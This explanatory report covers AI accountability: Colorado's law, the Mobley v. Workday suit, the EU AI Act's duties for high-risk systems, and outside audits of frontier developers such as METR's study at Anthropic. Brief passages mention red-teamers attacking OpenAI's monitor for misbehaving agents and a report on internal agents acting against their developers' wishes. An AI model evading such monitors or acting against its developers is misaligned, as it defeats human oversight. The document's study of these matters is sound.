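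Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators can no longer assume that the firm using a system understands and controls its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when several firms' products interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, which makes the paper's support for regulating suppliers more notable.

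The paper deals with British and EU regulation, where responsibility often depends on what a firm could have foreseen. Unpredictability is less of an obstacle in a disparate-impact case, because the plaintiff must prove an effect and its cause but not that anyone expected it.

### Colorado's division of duties

Legislators can assign duties to each firm in advance, as the EU has done in its AI Act. Colorado tried this in 2024 with a law on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. The law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave each further duties suited to its position.

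| Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Give deployers information on the system's uses, limits, training data and testing | Run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year |
| Publish a summary of its systems and how it manages their risks | Tell people that it is using the system |
| Report discovered discrimination to the state attorney general and known deployers | Explain unfavourable decisions and offer correction of data and, where feasible, human review |

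The Colorado law would have required a vendor like Workday to give employers the information they needed for their assessments. An applicant would have learned that an AI system was involved and why it counted against her. But she could not have sued under the law, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

The law never took effect. After objections from industry, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps the developer's duty to inform deployers, along with notices, explanations and human review for the people affected. In December 2026, applicants in Colorado therefore still had to rely on older discrimination laws like the ones Mobley is using.

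### What a lawsuit can and cannot do

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over evidence, whereas New York's auditors sometimes could not get data even from a client's vendor. Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features, and the plaintiffs obtained testimony about how many applications the platform handled. A court can also award damages or order a company to change its product. Mobley has asked for both, but the court has not yet granted either.

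A company cannot disclose data that nobody collected. According to Workday, the records it handed over do not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are serious gaps in an age-discrimination case, and they resemble the missing data on race and sex in New York's audits.

Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. By the hearing in March 2027, the case will be four years old, and no court will have ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs may have caused some of the delay. A judge accused their lawyers of unreasonable delays, which the lawyers disputed while seeking other organisations to join them as co-counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Workday has tried several times to end or narrow the case, and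 in July 2026 Lin refused to let it appeal early on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

People must also know they have grounds to sue. The age collective includes only people whom Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened." Workday now argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. But applicants see only a rejection email, while Workday and its customers hold any record of a score.

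In January 2026, job applicants took a different approach to this problem by suing Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal act gives people the right to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them for employers. If a court decides that Eightfold's assessments are such reports, applicants could ask to see them without first proving discrimination.

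## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by law along the supply chain

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is deciding whether a vendor can be held liable for rejections made years ago. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead assigns duties to each firm in advance. The most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for eight sensitive areas, including hiring, welfare and policing (Annex III). Annex III includes credit scoring, except when it is used to detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. If the bank that refused the woman's loan were in the EU, its scoring tool would be high-risk, the vendor would be the provider (the Act's word for a developer), and the bank would be the deployer.

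The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Annex III covers decisions about welfare benefits, but the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's calculation, which divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights, was such a rule.

Most of the duties on high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, the loan case will look like this:

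| Step | Duty | Article | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Find and reduce foreseeable risks; examine training data for bias | 9, 10 | Vendor |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and instructions; build in automatic logging | 11–13 | Vendor |
| Safeguards | Make the tool accurate, secure and possible for people to oversee | 14, 15 | Vendor |
| Organisation | Run a quality management system | 17 | Vendor |
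| Before sale | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, register the tool | 43, 47–49 | Vendor |
| Before use | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | 27 | Bank |
| Use | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, keep logs, tell applicants | 26 | Bank |
| After sale | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | 72, 73 | Vendor, with information from the bank |
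| Supervision | Inspect the tool and order repairs or withdrawal | 74, 79 | Market surveillance authority |
| Rights protection | Obtain documents | 77 | Equality bodies and similar authorities |
| Complaint | Complain to the authority; obtain an explanation from the bank | 85, 86 | Applicant |

### What the vendor does before the sale

The vendor must manage risks throughout the tool's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, and test the tool against thresholds it set beforehand. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, and the vendor is the first to judge whether it is. Under SMACTR, the company being audited also made this judgement.

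Checking the data for bias may require information about applicants' ethnicity, which was often missing from New York's audits. The Act allows vendors to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases, if no other data would suffice, and the omnibus extended this permission to deployers. One condition is that no other party may access the data, which protects applicants but could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the vendor's test.

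The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. That is short for someone who needs the logs as evidence. Mobley, for example, sued in 2023 over rejections dating back to 2017. The Act also lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, but not for the logs of a credit-scoring tool. The vendor could therefore log many events without recording what a reviewer needs.

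The quality management system is a set of written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and incident reporting. It must state which managers and staff are responsible for each task, which should make it easier to trace a fault when many people were involved. The omnibus lets smaller companies scale down some of these requirements.

### Who checks that the tool complies

Before selling the tool, the vendor must establish that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The vendor can do this in one of two ways, depending on the system.

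In the first, the vendor assesses itself, following the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The vendor checks its quality system against Article 17, then its documentation against the technical requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan for the tool match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before the tool goes on sale.

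In the second, the vendor engages a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality system and technical documentation. It can also inspect the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the model's parameters.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, welfare and everything else in Annex III except biometrics | The provider |
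| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

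The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The bank manager's choice of a cut-off probably would not count as one if the vendor's instructions leave that choice to customers. In that case, no assessment would cover the decision that led to the woman being refused.

### What the bank does

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the tool's instructions and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, the bank must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authority. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used in decisions about them. This would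 have helped the applicants in Mobley's case, who saw only a rejection email.

The Act eases some duties for banks because other laws already regulate them. A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance counts as having monitored the tool, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records.

The bank must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a CV-scoring tool does not have to do it. The assessment describes:

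- how and how often the bank will use the tool
- which groups it may affect and how it could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The bank sends the result to the authority but does not have to publish it. Article 27 does not forbid the bank from going ahead after a troubling assessment, though other laws might. Under the omnibus, the bank may reuse parts of its data-protection assessment, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, will provide a questionnaire. Both save work, but a questionnaire is easy to fill in without much thought, as Raji and colleagues warned about checklists.

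### Incidents and inspections

A serious incident can be a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so evidence that the tool discriminates against women could count as one. The bank must immediately inform the vendor, then the authority. The vendor must report to the authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if the incident may have caused a death.

The market surveillance authority is the national body that polices products on sale. For a bank's lending tool, it is normally the country's financial supervisor. It can demand the documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. It can also order the vendor to correct the tool or take it off the market. Most breaches by providers and deployers carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.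 These fines do not cover the impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so penalties for those depend largely on national law.

Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. The 2024 version let them request these documents themselves. Since the omnibus, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The change gives companies a single point of contact, but it also makes an equality body partly dependent on a financial supervisor's willingness to obtain the documents. Robodebt gives reason for concern about this dependence, because the Ombudsman in that case relied on what two departments chose to send.

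### The applicant's explanation

The refused applicant can complain to the authority, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her own case. She does have a right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements ought to include the manager's cut-off as well as the score. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, even if an employee made the final choice.

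*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 is unlikely to achieve much, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to explanation.

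The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the older GDPR right broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month was entitled to learn how the credit assessment had actually used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Article 86 adds most where a person plays a real part in the decision, because the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement.

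### When a deployer becomes a provider

A bank takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank changes a system's purpose in this way when it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants. The chatbot's maker is then no longer the provider of that system.

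The omnibus sets out what the original provider must still give the new one: documentation, a description of the system's known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. Refusing can now lead to a fine. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore avoid them with a sentence in its terms of use, and the bank would have to assess a system it cannot examine.

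Vendors often build on general-purpose models made by others, and the Act has separate rules for the makers of those models. Under Article 53, they must give firms that build on a model up-to-date documentation of its capabilities and limits, publish a summary of its training data, and give the AI Office technical documentation on request. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can test models and impose fines.

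In the earlier example, a model update lowered the scores of job applicants with gaps in employment. Article 53 requires the model's maker to keep its documentation current, but not to test how an update affects hiring. The vendor would have to get that information through its contract with the maker. Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers covering the information and technical access the vendor needs, but it does not ensure that a small vendor can negotiate good terms.

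Supervision can also be split along the supply chain. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the scoring tool, the AI Office usually supervises it, while the financial supervisor remains responsible for an unrelated bank that uses the tool. A supervisor that suspects a fault in the tool can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

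### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Apply since February 2025; new bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material apply since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Applies since February 2025; the omnibus reduced it to a duty to support learning, with no guaranteed level |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Apply since August 2025, with the AI Office able to enforce them since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
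| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) | Applies since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to mark their output |
| Provider and deployer duties for Annex III systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in Annex I products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reports, supervision and explanations (Articles 72–86) | Mostly apply on paper since August 2026 |

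artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation (the last row), and the omnibus did not move that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR.

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy by then may keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Lenders retrain scoring models from time to time, and the omnibus does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament's *AI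 Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028, which is correct for new systems but too early for many old ones.

The omnibus's own preamble blames the delay on late standards and on member states' slowness in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Enforcement of the parts already in effect began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). For high-risk systems, much of the apparatus is still missing:

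- **Standards.** The preamble urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the new dates will apply whether or not they are.
- **Notified bodies.** The omnibus introduced the codes that define what each body may assess. Bodies already approved under product laws may assess AI in those products for now, but must apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The Commission's guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of Annex III systems need it.

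Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could still agree with her about the omnibus, since a delay does not give supervisors more staff.

### Providers that check themselves

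In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider normally decides whether its own system complies. The provider may also decide that a system is not high-risk if the system performs only a minor task and does not profile people. It must still register the system, name the exemption it relies on in the public entry, and keep its assessment for the authorities. But the omnibus removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds in the entry, so journalists and campaign groups will not learn from it why the provider thinks the exemption applies.

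A company's own tests can be accurate and still make its system look better than it is, as when IBM counted only its face program's most confident answers. A provider that chooses its own measures and thresholds can do the same, at least until standards limit those choices.

Defenders of self-assessment can answer that outside certification has failed too. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants themselves, though they had to act on signs of trouble. Article 43 also lets an AI provider choose its notified body, and the provider pays for the assessment, so there is a risk that it will pick a lenient auditor.

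Another defence is that authorities can inspect afterwards, with access that the auditors in *Gender Shades* never had. This depends on how good the authorities are. New York's department missed most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller's staff later found. An EU supervisor will have stronger powers, but it too has to notice that something is wrong.

The criticism is therefore right about the conflict of interest, but sending every provider to a notified body of its choice would only partly remove that conflict. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems if self-assessment proves inadequate and enough notified bodies are available. It would first have to extend the list of codes, which covers regulated products and three kinds of biometric system but not credit scoring or hiring. The AI Office's new powers offer a more promising model. The Office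 can appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises, so companies do not choose their own, and it can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. However, national authorities supervise most credit-scoring tools and would need money to do the same.

### Human overseers

The Act relies on people to catch what these checks miss. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that someone can understand its limits, override it or stop it, and mentions the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The bank provides the person who oversees the tool.

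In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look safe enough to use. In a 2019 experiment similar to the loan case, he and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict, with an algorithm's help, whether borrowers would repay loans and whether defendants would break the terms of their release. The participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or their own, and did not rely on it more when it performed better.

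Those participants were not loan officers, and professionals have sometimes done better. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had made the screening tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the family's records. A bank employee who sees only a score of 67 and a cut-off of 70 has nothing to check the score against. In Robodebt, a manual step did not help because staff applied the same unlawful rule.

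Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) added a second objection in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. She drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them. The Uber case in Arizona later followed the same pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

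The AI Act guards against this to some extent, because its duties and fines fall on the vendor and the bank, not on the employee who clicked "approve". The bank may still blame that employee internally. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisation chart does not prove oversight and advises them to document a named reviewer, that person's authority, what should trigger an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is sound advice, because the record would show whether the reviewer had any power to intervene, but it would also give the bank a named person to blame when something goes wrong.

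Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before using an algorithm. Under Article 27, the bank only has to describe its oversight. The bank could test that oversight with little effort by slipping 100 applications with deliberately wrong scores into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers caught five, the financial supervisor would have grounds to ask why the bank was relying on them.

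## Outside assessment of the leading AI developers

The EU's AI Office can test general-purpose AI models, but most outside assessors of the companies that develop the most capable ones still work by invitation. The developer chooses the assessor, decides what it may see and often has a say in what it publishes. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on an unusually deep examination of this kind. It had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

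### What a product test would miss

A chatbot can pass every test and still come from a company with serious problems. Thieves might be able to steal the model, employees might be using a more capable, unreleased version, or managers might have overruled their safety team to meet a launch date.

Outsiders have begun to test AI developers' internal systems. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Customers never use that system, so testing ChatGPT would not have revealed these flaws.

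*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full examination in which the auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to unpublished information. The paper defines "frontier" as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Three of its many authors worked at METR, so it is not a neutral source on whether more organisations like METR are needed.

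The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, from ordinary errors to pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of a model or of users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine software, hardware and management together, and warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. Their proposal leaves out companies that only use other firms' models, but they think an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model it uses.

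They set several conditions for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

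Audits differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe these differences.

| Level | Access and checking | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold | The best existing practice; recommended now for frontier AI generally |
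| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk as a whole, as well as how a system behaves | The next goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes less for granted and checks more claims directly | Firmer conclusions about the company's systems, processes and risks, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
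| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to expose deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels generally take longer and cost more, because the auditor must confirm things that a lower-level audit would assume. The level describes confidence in the findings and is not a safety grade. A company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit after doing well at AAL-1 because the auditor saw more.

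Deception is a realistic concern. A developer could mislead an AAL-1 auditor much as a government department misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to determine whether Anthropic's internal capabilities had begun to grow faster and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The answers matter for safety because an AI system that helps build a better successor could make each generation arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check it.

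The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gave it the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees, which comes to roughly half a year of work for one person, and they held about fifteen interviews.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place a model that was never released to the public on the same timeline as the released ones. But METR did not use the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,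 2026). Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

The main measurement that METR could publish used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. If it rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9.

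| Measure | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

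The last row comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It also measures something different from the other rows. A researcher who sets up an experiment twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

The other figures vary with METR's assumptions, such as how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row is a better guide to how much is unknown. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

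Access to unreleased models affected the result. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. The internal scores made a lasting change look more likely.

METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that software can grade. Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the assessment accepted the figure of about two.

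### How much of the acceleration was due to AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

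Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He points to the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. If AI lets them think of and program more experiments, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to run them. He illustrates this with a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

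If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour, that alone raises the rate of progress by about 46%. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, the rate of progress doubles. The dispute is partly about whether to credit AI with the gain from the extra computing power, since AI may have been the company's reason for buying it. But the dispute also affects policy, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on computing power for research would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

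### The August risk report

Anthropic's written safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

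In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

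In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote its conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public statement was literally true if the real figure was 1.97, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that Anthropic might already have passed 2. Outsiders could not have made this criticism without seeing the private version.

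METR published both documents on 5 November. That same week, Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that its August report had been wrong. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed to the amendment, but Anthropic also had reason to be careful because of the listing, since misleading investors can bring legal penalties.

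### Which assurance level this resembles

The exercise seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe them, though this is an interpretation, not an official rating. As in an AAL-2 assessment, METR saw a great deal of non-public information, compared a private report with the public one, and studied the company's research as a whole instead of a single product.

But METR's review covered only one kind of risk, and an AAL-2 audit would also have to consider other matters, including security and who can stop a launch. METR also relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, and it could not have rerun benchmarks on the unreleased models to check for false scores. There is no sign that anyone gave it false scores, but ruling that out would take the kind of checking reserved for the highest level.

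### Who controls what the public sees

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but must still rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

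One particularly unfortunate gap is the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, was holding back Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to Mowshowitz. The finding is among METR's most worrying, because a bottleneck might stop the acceleration from feeding on itself.

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to keep competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives more general reasons for secrecy: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories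 how to go faster.

Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details should stay confidential, including some that would help people break a model's safeguards. McCandlish's argument has some force too, because publishing ways to speed up research would work against the industry slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served.

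Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably a more sensitive subject than this risk, since competitors could learn more from it.

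In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is a real protection, but a limited one if the company can still redact the analysis. In November METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, but it could not publish most of the best evidence for them.

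A more promising arrangement would give the full text to someone with authority over the company. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, with a summary for the public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Bovens's terms, METR questioned Anthropic and judged its answers, but the only consequence it could impose was publicity, and Anthropic controlled much of what METR could make public.

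### Unpaid, but dependent on access

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AI companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Its assessment at Anthropic is hard to classify as either hired or uncommissioned, because METR took no payment but worked under an agreement with the company.

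Taking no fee removes the most obvious reason to please the client. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate next time. So far the record is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but found that the report did not support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Three months after the review, Anthropic gave METR deeper access.

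That is how one company treated one assessor, and Anthropic could have chosen differently. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These would do little to secure auditors' access, which would have to come from a law or from a contract the company cannot easily end.

### Too few assessors

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. An assessor that has seen inside several companies can compare them and pass on good practice. But a blind spot in METR's methods could weaken assessments of most leading developers at once, as well as the advice the AI Office receives.

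If each of those five companies took in a team of six, together they would need thirty people who understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test has gone wrong. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, which is reasonable but excludes many people who learned the subject by working there. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods, which would further reduce the supply of evaluators, at least at first. They also suggest that small groups form consortia to cover the range of skills, and that an accreditation scheme certify specialists at different levels.

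Anthropic has begun to seek a wider range of outside assessors. It is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with the AI company Hugging Face. It made these arrangements after signing the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. More assessors would ease the shortage, but secrets could then leak from more places. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

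### Whether the methods can keep up

An assessment can also go out of date. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, or 77 days, and Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions behind its findings, and want the findings to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily.

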